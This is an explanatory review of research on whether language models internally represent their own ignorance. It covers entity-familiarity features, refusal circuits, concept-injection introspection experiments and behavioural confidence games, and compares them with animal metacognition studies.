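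A question set split equally among four groups (both models right, both wrong, only A right and only B right) would avoid both problems. B's marker would then predict whether A is right no better or worse than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.5.

The labels also need to be stable. Ashuach and colleagues graded one greedy answer to each question, so many of the disagreements may involve weakly known facts, where a small change of wording could reverse the result. The labels for such facts often changed when Aijaz and colleagues sampled new answers. A fairer test would ask each question many times and keep only those that each model reliably gets right or wrong.

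The predictor should not see the answer, because judging an answer mainly tests whether the predictor knows the right one. The observer should be about as capable as the model and learn from the same graded examples, and each should take a turn observing the other. The cleanest test would train two copies of one model on texts that differ only in which obscure facts they include. For example, one text could include Kalai's birthday and the other text another academic's. If each copy was then more confident about the birthday in its own text, the fame of the two men and the wording of the questions could not explain the difference.

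## What inside a language model marks a question as unknown

To test whether a model uses the information that probes find in its internal states, researchers have to locate the part of the state that carries it, change that part, and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Features for known and unknown names

At each layer, a language model represents every token it has read as a list of a few thousand numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than the list has places. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

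(squared difference between the list and the sum) + λ × (number of patterns in use)

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short sums. Researchers call the patterns *features* and label each one by reading the passages in which it is active. They can then switch a feature on by adding a multiple of its pattern to the list, or switch it off by altering the model so that no part of it can produce the pattern. If the model's answers change, and random features have much less effect, the feature helps to control the answers.

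In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group of names and not on the other, and kept those that separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

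One feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features also tended to be active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter assistant declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It declined far fewer when they removed the feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and led the assistant to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern added to strengthen a feature was about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point, so the experiment shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it normally does.

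The autoencoders were fitted to the base model, yet the features they found controlled refusals in the assistant. Next-token training had therefore already produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and post-training seems to have connected it to declining to answer. The model also uses the distinction in prediction. Some of its *attention heads*, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, retrieve facts from a name. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, these heads took less information from the name, even when the name was famous.

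### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with pickleball. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The tracing suggests the following steps:

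1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be active by default for any name.
3. Features related to sport favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them, and Haiku begins its apology.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

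Haiku therefore does not have to detect that a fact is missing. It declines unless something cancels the default.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features inside Haiku. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the successful changes had to be very large. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit is probably real but only partly determines whether Haiku answers.

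The default can also fail, because a familiar name can cancel it even when Haiku cannot answer the question correctly. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined the question about Karpathy too.

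### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied such errors on a larger scale. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*, meaning that it rested on something the model had learned about the subject. An example is placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name in text. They called the other errors *unassociated*, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of an unfamiliar Brenda Johnston. Llama completed 3,506 sentences correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

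Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The first three rows of the table show results for probes, and the last row shows results for a signal based only on how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Signal | AUC, Llama: associated errors | AUC, Llama: unassociated errors | AUC, Mistral: associated errors | AUC, Mistral: unassociated errors |
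|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Probes detect unassociated errors easily, but page views alone detect them nearly as well. This fits the view that much apparent self-knowledge is a judgement about how obscure the question is. Associated errors are much harder to detect, and the model's own probabilities don't help.

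That last result is compatible with good calibration. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors. A model that assigned 71% confidence to all of these answers would be calibrated on them, but its confidence would not distinguish the correct answers from the errors.

Associated errors are also more common for subjects that users are likely to ask about. For the least viewed subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

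Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it could not distinguish these two groups. When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate on new questions that had led to such errors rose to only 33%.

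Some of this overlap is inevitable, because an error counts as associated under the sorting method only if it depends on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this but found the same similarity when they disrupted the model's states directly instead of blocking the flow of information between them. The overlap is also incomplete, since an AUC of 0.69 means the last token's state still carries some information about which answers are wrong.

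### Probes and the model's own verdict

The results help to explain why probes trained by Hadas Orgad and colleagues on one dataset often did poorly on another. A probe that detects recall would do well on datasets where most errors are inventions about obscure subjects, and badly where most are false associations about familiar ones. A probe that detects truth in general should do well on both. In Cheang and colleagues' tests on Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.9 for unassociated errors alone to about 0.8 for a mixture of both kinds.

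A model's internal information about what it doesn't know can affect whether it answers a question but have little effect on its replies about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal states distinguished them from known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, but the known and unknown features had only a slight effect on these replies. The same features had a large effect on whether the model declined to answer.

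### Planting a concept

A model that could observe itself failing to recall a fact could report its ignorance more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can notice their internal states at all. He recorded a model's state just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average state for other words, and used the difference as a pattern for the concept of bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its internal states in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

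Claude Opus 4.1, which tied with Opus 4 as the best of the models, succeeded about 20% of the time when a concept was injected at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injected pattern did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain its reports.

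The failures were often strange. For example, after Lindsey planted the concept of the ocean in a model, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Base models often reported thoughts that nobody had planted, and no base model did better than chance overall.

Lindsey does not count the circuit for known names as introspection. The mechanism that decides whether Haiku knows a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. So a model can judge its own knowledge with a circuit that has learned which names are familiar, without examining any attempt to recall facts about them.

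*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models detect planted thoughts, and describes a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that resembles Haiku's default. Late "gate" features favour the answer "No", and many earlier features suppress them when something unusual appears in the model's states. Restoring the gates to their normal activity cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The base model lacked this circuit and reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been planted. In the OLMo models, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training can therefore add a form of self-monitoring that, unlike the features for known names, did not come from next-token training.

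A model can detect that a concept was planted without having access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in up to 53.9% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong answers were "apple" 74.8% of the time. Some of its reports were also doubtful. In one setting where detection seemed genuine, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported planted thoughts more often.

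A signal may also exist without appearing in the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one turn of a conversation, then removed them and asked about them in the next turn. The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a text explaining how models might access their earlier states, while the probability of a "yes" when no concept had been planted rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. The signal was much clearer in the model's later layers, but the last few layers weakened it before the reply.

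Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is introspection. The models tested could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input text, so they may only be detecting that something is out of place. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that the components that detect anomalies also help report signals that arise within the model itself. This makes the mechanism more relevant to ordinary self-monitoring, but a planted thought, such as one about bread, is still very different from a failure to recall a fact, such as someone's birthday.

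### Familiarity, possession of a fact, or correctness

The features for known names mainly represent familiarity with a subject. Ferrando and colleagues chose them by comparing names, not individual facts. A language model's state at one word also cannot depend on later words, so in "The film 12 Angry Men was directed by", the known-name feature is active before the model has read which fact it must supply. The feature can therefore indicate that the model has facts about the film, but not that it knows the director. Such a feature would be enough to make a model decline to give Adam Kalai's birthday, but not to stop Haiku from inventing a paper by Karpathy.

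There is less evidence that anything inside a model marks whether it knows a particular fact. Some of Haiku's "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, so they may mark a familiar name rather than a known answer. The probes did slightly better than page views, and Ashuach and colleagues found a weak private signal on questions where models disagree. Both results suggest that the states reflect recall as well as fame. A better test would keep the subject fixed and compare facts that the model reliably gets right with facts it reliably gets wrong. If the same mark were present for Karpathy's profession but absent for his papers, it would represent more than a familiar name.

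Predicting whether an answer will be correct is harder still. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma assistant that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 before the model answered. The feature was also active on news reports about a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a patient whose condition nobody had disclosed. It seems to represent that something is unknown, which makes it a useful warning sign when a model has nothing to recall. But it may not activate when the model recalls something false, such as that Obama was born in Chicago.

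## How experiments test whether animals monitor their own uncertainty

*Metacognition* means monitoring one's own mental states and using the result to guide behavior. Animals cannot report a feeling of doubt, so researchers have to infer it from their choices. A monkey that avoids hard tests may be responding to its own failing memory, or it may have learned that tests of a certain kind rarely end in food. Similarly, a language model may decline a question only because a name is unfamiliar. Some researchers have since offered language models choices like those used with animals.

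### A response that declines the trial

The basic experiment gives an animal easy and hard trials and lets it skip a trial by making an extra response. *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes a version in which monkeys sort lines, circles or patches of light into two classes. They make most of their mistakes near the border between the classes. Skipping a trial brings neither reward nor punishment, and monkeys often skip the trials they are most likely to get wrong.

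J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study in 1995, with a bottlenose dolphin. As Hampton explains in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), the dolphin had to press a left paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle replaced the trial with a very easy one. The dolphin seldom used this paddle for low tones, but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it also tended to hesitate. Rhesus monkeys later showed the same pattern when judging how densely dots filled a box.

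Hampton accepts that the dolphin regulated its choices well but gives three explanations that do not require it to consult its own mind:

- The hard tones were always those just below 2,100 hertz, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle when it heard them.
- It could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself hesitating.
- All three paddles were available at once. When the dolphin had no strong inclination to press left or right, it was more likely to press the remaining paddle. Psychologists call this *response competition*.

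He calls such mechanisms *public* because they do not depend on anything that only the animal can detect. A psychologist has to search her memory to judge whether she knows the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. She can say without searching that she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, and a friend could predict this about as accurately. Only the first judgement needs the privileged access that researchers have looked for in language models.

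### Choosing before the test appears

In 2001, Hampton tried to rule out the public mechanisms in an experiment with two rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. On some trials, the monkey could accept or decline the test after the delay, before the test images appeared. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a guaranteed but less attractive food. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

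Higher accuracy on tests a monkey chooses to take than on forced tests shows that the choice carries information about memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey remembers the image on 60% of trials and otherwise picks one of four images at random. It will get 70% of forced tests right. If it declines a third of the optional tests at random, it will also get 70% of the remaining ones right. If it declines exactly the tests on which it has forgotten the image, it will get all of the remaining ones right.

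Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the memory tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. They decided whether to take a test before the images to choose from appeared, so neither response competition nor hesitation over those images can explain the difference. They also declined the test more often after longer delays, and nearly always when Hampton showed them no image to remember.

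These last two results are weaker evidence that the monkeys monitored their own memory, because anyone watching could also see that a delay was long or that no image had appeared. Pigeons also decline more tests after long delays, but they are no more accurate on the tests they accept, which suggests that they go by the delay and not by their memory. One of Hampton's two monkeys behaved like the pigeons when the delays varied.

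Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, tested six males and adjusted the difficulty for each one separately. During training, they lengthened a monkey's delay by four seconds after any session with more than 70% right answers and shortened it by two seconds after any session with fewer than 45%. The monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and after the test appeared, so the basic finding of 2001 does not depend on two unusual animals.

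### Learning which stimuli pay badly

The main rival explanation is *associative learning*, in which an animal learns which responses bring rewards in which circumstances. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), built a mathematical model of such a learner and applied it to Foote and Crystal's experiment with rats. The rats received signals lasting 2 to 8 seconds. One response earned food after signals shorter than 4 seconds, and another earned food after longer ones. A wrong answer earned nothing, while a third response always earned half as much food as a correct answer.

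The model makes two assumptions. The rat perceives durations with some random error, and it chooses whichever response has paid best for signals that seemed to last about as long as the present one. If half the food were worth exactly half as much to the rat, it would never take the sure option, since even a guess is right half the time. But many animals prefer a fixed reward to a variable one with the same average. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore let the value of a reward grow more slowly than its size:

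value = (amount of food)^*c*

The model fits the rats' choices best when *c* = 0.46, which makes half the food worth 0.5^0.46, or 73% of the full reward. The model then declines whenever its chance of being right is below 73%. With the best-fitting amount of random error (a standard deviation of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale), it declines when a signal seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. For eight durations spaced evenly on that scale, these values give the following results.

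| Length of signal | Trials declined | Right answers when the model accepts | Right answers when it has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 8 seconds | 11% | 99% | 97% |
| 2.4 or 6.6 seconds | 23% | 97% | 90% |
| 3.0 or 5.4 seconds | 37% | 88% | 78% |
| 3.6 or 4.4 seconds | 47% | 66% | 60% |

The model declines hard trials more often than easy ones, and it is more accurate on the trials it accepts. These were the two standard signs of metacognition, yet the model has no mechanism for monitoring its own state. It shows a stronger effect than the rats did, since their accuracy improved only on the hardest signals.

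The gain in accuracy appears even among signals of the same length. Because of the random error, a 4.4-second signal sometimes seems to last 4 seconds and sometimes 6, and the model declines when it seems to last 4. An observer with a stopwatch could not predict which of these trials the model would decline. An animal can thus act on information that nobody else has without representing that it is uncertain.

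This account has more trouble explaining memory tests. When Jozefowiez and colleagues modelled forgetting as growing random error, the model's rate of declining the test rose and then fell as the delay lengthened, whereas Hampton's monkeys declined more often the longer the delay. The model matched the monkeys only when it could also learn how much reward to expect at each delay. Hampton's monkeys had just 100 trials with the varied delays in which to learn this, but they had trained extensively with two delays and might have generalised from those. One monkey seemed to base its choices on the delay, which makes this more plausible.

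### Risk without self-monitoring

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued since 2008 that even clever and flexible choices in these experiments require only *first-order* states, which are about the world, not the animal's own mind. His early version of the argument relied on beliefs and desires that vary in strength. Suppose a macaque believes with strength 0.52 that a box is dense and with strength 0.48 that it is sparse. A right answer is worth 1, the time-out after a wrong answer is worth −1, and moving on to the next trial is worth 0.3. Answering "dense" is then worth only 0.04 on average, so the macaque skips the trial. If the belief that the box is dense had strength 0.9, answering would be worth 0.8, so the macaque would answer. Neither choice requires the macaque to have a belief about its own beliefs.

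To explain close decisions, Carruthers added a mechanism that holds back an action when a rival plan is almost as strong and makes the animal look for more information. Defenders of animal metacognition reply that such a mechanism checks the products of the animal's own thinking, which is much of what they meant by "metacognition".

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that one process can control another without representing it. Attention controls what an animal perceives, for example, but nobody counts that as metacognition. In their account, a monkey skips a trial because it estimates the risk of answering. It imagines answering, foresees a dull time-out and prefers to move on. They explain Hampton's memory test the same way. A monkey that still has the image in mind finds the test attractive and one that has lost it does not, but neither needs to notice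 whether it has the memory.

Carruthers and Williams cite a human experiment by Nicholson and colleagues. Participants took a skipping test like the monkeys' and also stated how confident they were. Their scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others at skipping trials but worse at judging their confidence. If both tests used a single ability to monitor one's own mind, people good at one should tend to be good at the other. Carruthers and Williams admit that there might instead be two separate abilities. A correlation near zero can also arise when a test measures differences between individuals poorly.

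Carruthers and Williams accept that a macaque has an internal state that differs between cases it remembers and cases it has forgotten, and that this state guides its behaviour. In the terms introduced earlier for language models, the macaque contains information about its ignorance and uses it. Carruthers and Williams deny only that the macaque represents the ignorance as its own.

### Experiments aimed at the reward explanation

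An animal that uses first-order reasoning can cope with a new task at once, while one that has only learned by association which stimuli bring poor rewards should have to learn again. Several experiments test for this difference, and their results count against the associative explanation more than against Carruthers's first-order explanation.

A monkey might treat the "uncertain" response, which skips the trial, as a label for stimuli of medium density. Michael Beran and colleagues tested this with capuchin monkeys, as Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) recount in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. The capuchins learned one task with sparse, intermediate and dense boxes, and another with sparse and dense boxes and an "uncertain" response. They used the "intermediate" response well but rarely used the "uncertain" one, even when mistakes brought a penalty. Subias and colleagues infer that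 macaques, which do use the "uncertain" response, are probably not treating it as a third category.

But the intermediate response earned food and the uncertain one did not, so an animal that learned only from rewards and didn't mind risk would behave just like the capuchins. When Beran and colleagues later offered six possible answers instead of two, guesses succeeded less than 20% of the time, down from 50%, and the capuchins began to decline hard trials, though still not often. Carruthers and Williams take this as support for their account, because Carruthers had already suggested that capuchins were less sensitive to risk.

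An animal can hardly learn that a stimulus leads to poor outcomes if it never finds out how individual trials went. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman and colleagues (2010) withheld all feedback from macaques and people until the end of a block of trials, then gave it in a rearranged order. They also moved the participants on to new tasks under these conditions. Both species still declined the most difficult trials.

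Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied that simple reinforcement learning could explain this result too. Delayed feedback still leaves some information about rewards. A block with many hard trials tends to end with more time-outs, so an animal that weakly associated every response in the block with those time-outs could slowly learn to avoid hard stimuli. Such slow learning less clearly explains success on new tasks.

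If declining a trial were a habit attached to certain stimuli, a distraction should disrupt it about as much as the other responses. Smith and colleagues gave macaques something else to keep in mind during the task, and *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) reports that this impaired the monkeys' judgements of uncertainty more than their answers. Other researchers temporarily switched off parts of macaques' frontal cortex, which made the animals worse at judging their own memories but no worse at remembering.

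Both results suggest that judging an answer involves processes beyond those that produce it. They do not refute Carruthers, because weighing risks also takes mental effort and may depend on the frontal cortex. The judgement could therefore involve processes separate from the memory and still be about risk rather than the memory itself.

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) trained rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers to a perceptual task and then gave them a memory test. In the memory test, described in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys saw six pictures, picked the familiar one out of nine, and then touched an icon for high or low confidence before learning whether they were right. They chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones. An association with particular stimuli cannot carry over from one task to the other, and even Jozefowiez and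 colleagues say this result may be hard to explain with their model.

Response time is one public cue that does carry over between tasks. The monkeys took longer over answers that turned out to be wrong and also bet less on them, so they could have learned to bet low after a slow answer. Letting monkeys skip a question before they answer it would remove this cue. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, trained monkeys to use such a skip response on a perceptual task and then tested whether they used it sensibly in other tasks. Hampton describes the transfer found in studies of this kind as at least weak. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* points out that earlier tests had covered only memory for single items. The monkeys in that study could also judge whether they remembered which of two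 images had come first.

Washburn and colleagues tried to isolate a private cue more directly by disrupting a monkey's memory with a magnetic pulse to the brain. The monkey still declined trials appropriately, although it could not tell from the images or the delay that it had lost the memory. This result comes from only one animal.

### Looking for missing information

Declining a trial is an artificial response that monkeys may take thousands of trials to learn. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter designed a more natural test in 2001. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can choose only one tube but may bend down and look through them first. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques look more often when they have not seen where the food went.

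An ape that looks into tubes for food before choosing one could be following the rule "search until you see food, then take it". Two results don't fit this rule. When Call made looking harder, apes cut back mainly on looking when they had already seen the food go in, and kept looking when they hadn't. Apes that could use sound to find food also looked less after an experimenter shook the correct tube and made the food rattle.

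Response competition is harder to exclude. An animal that knows where the food is may reach for it so quickly that it does not look first. If so, better food should make it reach sooner and look less. Apes instead looked more when the food was better, and Japanese macaques did not look less for peanuts than for carrots. Subias and colleagues later gave Japanese macaques a single tube that they knew contained food. The monkeys still looked into it, and looked more for better food. Animals may therefore sometimes look unnecessarily because they enjoy seeing food, which makes this test of response competition harder to interpret.

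Long training cannot account for all of the behaviour. Rosati and Santos gave free-ranging rhesus macaques one trial each, with two tubes arranged in a V. Monkeys that had not seen where the food went tended to go to the point of the V, where they could look into both tubes. Monkeys that had seen it tended to go straight to the correct end.

Carruthers and Williams attribute these searches to curiosity, which they regard as directed at a question about the world, such as where the food is. In their view, an animal becomes curious when it fails to recall the answer, but it need not think about its own ignorance. Pigeons will accept less food in exchange for learning a few seconds early whether any is coming, yet they do poorly on most tests of metacognition. This suggests that an animal can want information without monitoring its own knowledge.

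The evidence from capuchins doesn't clearly support either side. Some capuchins look into transparent tubes, or into bent tubes where they could never see the food. When looking takes more effort, they look less, whether or not they have seen the food go in. They do better when there are fewer places to search, so their mistakes may come partly from the demands of the task.

### Confidence that follows misleading cues

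People often judge their memories by how easily they take something in. In one experiment, participants expected to remember large-print words better than small-print ones, but recalled both equally well. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a similar illusion in rhesus monkeys.

The monkeys had to match images and bet tokens on their answers, which they later exchanged for food. A low bet always earned one token. A high bet earned three tokens if the answer was right and cost three if it was wrong. With a probability *p* of being right, a high bet earns on average

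3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

which is more than one token only when *p* is above two thirds. The experimenters drew half the images in black and half in light grey, on a white background. The monkeys bet high more often on the black images, although they were no better at matching them. The effect was small, but it held whether they bet before or after answering.

Associative learning could still explain why the monkeys bet based on contrast even though doing so lost them tokens, so this is weaker evidence against it than Ferrigno and colleagues suggest. An animal could have learned elsewhere that clear images are easy to deal with, then applied this where it did not help. The monkeys also bet more on complex and distinctive images, which they did match more accurately, so relying on an image's appearance was usually a good strategy.

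Monkeys share the illusion with people, but this does not show that they inspect their memories. Contrast is a public cue, and someone watching the screen could have used it to predict some of the monkeys' bets. Human confidence also depends on such cues, so it would be unreasonable to require that animals never use them. Subias and colleagues make a similar point against dismissing animal judgements that rely on these cues.

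### Criteria for animals without language

In 2009 Hampton set out four minimum requirements for these experiments. The animal must do something that researchers can score, such as a memory test, and its performance must vary. It must also have a second response, such as skipping or looking, from which researchers can infer monitoring, and that response must be related to its performance. The dolphin meets all four requirements, but so does the model of Jozefowiez and colleagues, so later experiments added stricter criteria.

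| Experiment | Carries over to new tasks | No reward after each trial | Judgement comes before the test appears | Cue hidden from observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, pitch of tones | not tested | no | no | not shown |
| Rats, length of signals | not tested | no | yes | not shown |
| Macaques, Hampton's memory test | only to new delays and missing images | no | yes | probable |
| Macaques, bets on answers (Kornell and colleagues) | yes | no | no | not shown |
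| Macaques, delayed feedback (Couchman and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | not shown |

Rhesus macaques meet each criterion in at least one experiment, but none of these experiments meets all four. Combining their results is reasonable only if the monkeys use the same mechanism throughout, and Hampton warns that they may not. For example, they might use response time when they bet and memory strength when they decline a test. Meeting the last criterion also does not establish monitoring, since the rat model acts on a private error in perception without monitoring anything.

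The evidence that great apes monitor their own uncertainty is incomplete. In one set of experiments, orangutans and gorillas could search for two grapes under one of several cups or take a cup that always held one grape. They tended to take the single grape when they lacked information, but when they had to choose before the memory test, only one animal in each experiment did so. Chimpanzees did better in a computer test where food appeared briefly at a dispenser some distance away. They set off for the dispenser more often after right answers than after wrong ones, before any signal showed whether they were right. Because they made this judgement after answering, they could again have based it on their response time.

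*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (*Primates*, 2025) rates the evidence for metacognition as strong in chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus macaques. It rates the evidence as moderate in bonobos, Japanese and lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons and capuchins, and weak in lemurs, which only one study has tested. Outside the primates, Hampton considers the evidence comparatively strong for rats and weak for pigeons and dogs. Some of these differences may reflect temperament or the amount of training each species received rather than ability.

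Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their mental processes, and that simple associative learning cannot explain everything they do. Researchers still dispute whether this is metacognition. Carruthers and Williams hold that metacognition requires a state that represents another mental state. Subias and colleagues call the ability to have such thoughts *declarative* metacognition and contrast it with *procedural* metacognition, in which a feeling such as uncertainty guides an animal that has no concept of uncertainty. Proust (2019), a philosopher who helped establish the procedural view, also compares two definitions of metacognition. Macaques that decline a test because they have forgotten the image are metacognitive under the procedural definition, but no experiment has yet shown that any nonhuman animal meets the stricter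 one.

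## Whether language models act on and report their own confidence

A monkey can show that it uses information about its own memory by skipping a hard trial, without reporting anything. Behavioral tests also suit language models, because models can imitate the many human descriptions of doubt in their training data. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore set aside models' self-reports and built two games in which a model scores better if it uses internal information about its own answers.

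### Passing a question to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions, along with the model's own ungraded answers and a made-up record of which questions the teammate got right. Ackerman had already tested each model on the game's questions and could therefore check whether it passed the ones it had got wrong to the teammate. The game tested 17 models, all released between early 2024 and August 2025, on science questions and factual questions, with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each type.

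A model could do well in this game just by recognising which questions look hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are linked after accounting for other variables. These included the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

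With these controls, many models still tended to keep the questions they had got right, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Part of the reason is that the models' token probabilities were a weak guide to which answers were right, with an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the models' decisions with how evenly they had spread their probability over the options in the earlier test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so some models made fair use of their token probabilities. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

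Surface features often predicted decisions to delegate at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and models often used them incorrectly. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better team member would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

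Models of similar ability also differed in how much they delegated. OpenAI's models almost always delegated too little, GPT-5 most of all. Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly for less obvious reasons. When the prompt allowed explanations, it put its score on the earlier questions at 22% in one reply and 64% in another, although nobody had told it a score.

The controls can remove only the features that Ackerman measured. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a stricter test, which compared models' yes-or-no judgements of their own success with predictions from outside classifiers. The classifiers read the question and, in some versions, the model's reasoning or its answer. In all but one combination of model and benchmark, at least one classifier predicted the model's success better than the model did. The models in the Delegate Game may likewise have relied on information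 that an observer could have obtained.

### Avoiding a hidden answer

In the Second Chance Game, a model is given a question it has answered before, with its earlier answer hidden. It is told that this answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. The model has to work out what it would have answered and give a different answer, but it does not have to judge whether the first one was right.

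Models often change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman subtracted how often they did so when the prompt said only that the earlier response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Some of this success could also have come from cruder strategies:

- A model that picked an option at random would do no better than chance on questions it had previously got wrong.
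- One that picked an implausible option would not favour its earlier second choice.
- One that simply became more erratic would spread its probability more evenly over the options.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than normal on both sets of multiple-choice questions in ways that none of these strategies could explain. The pattern of success across models differed between the two games, so Ackerman suggests that predicting one's answer and judging one's confidence are separate abilities.

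### Forming confidence and applying a threshold

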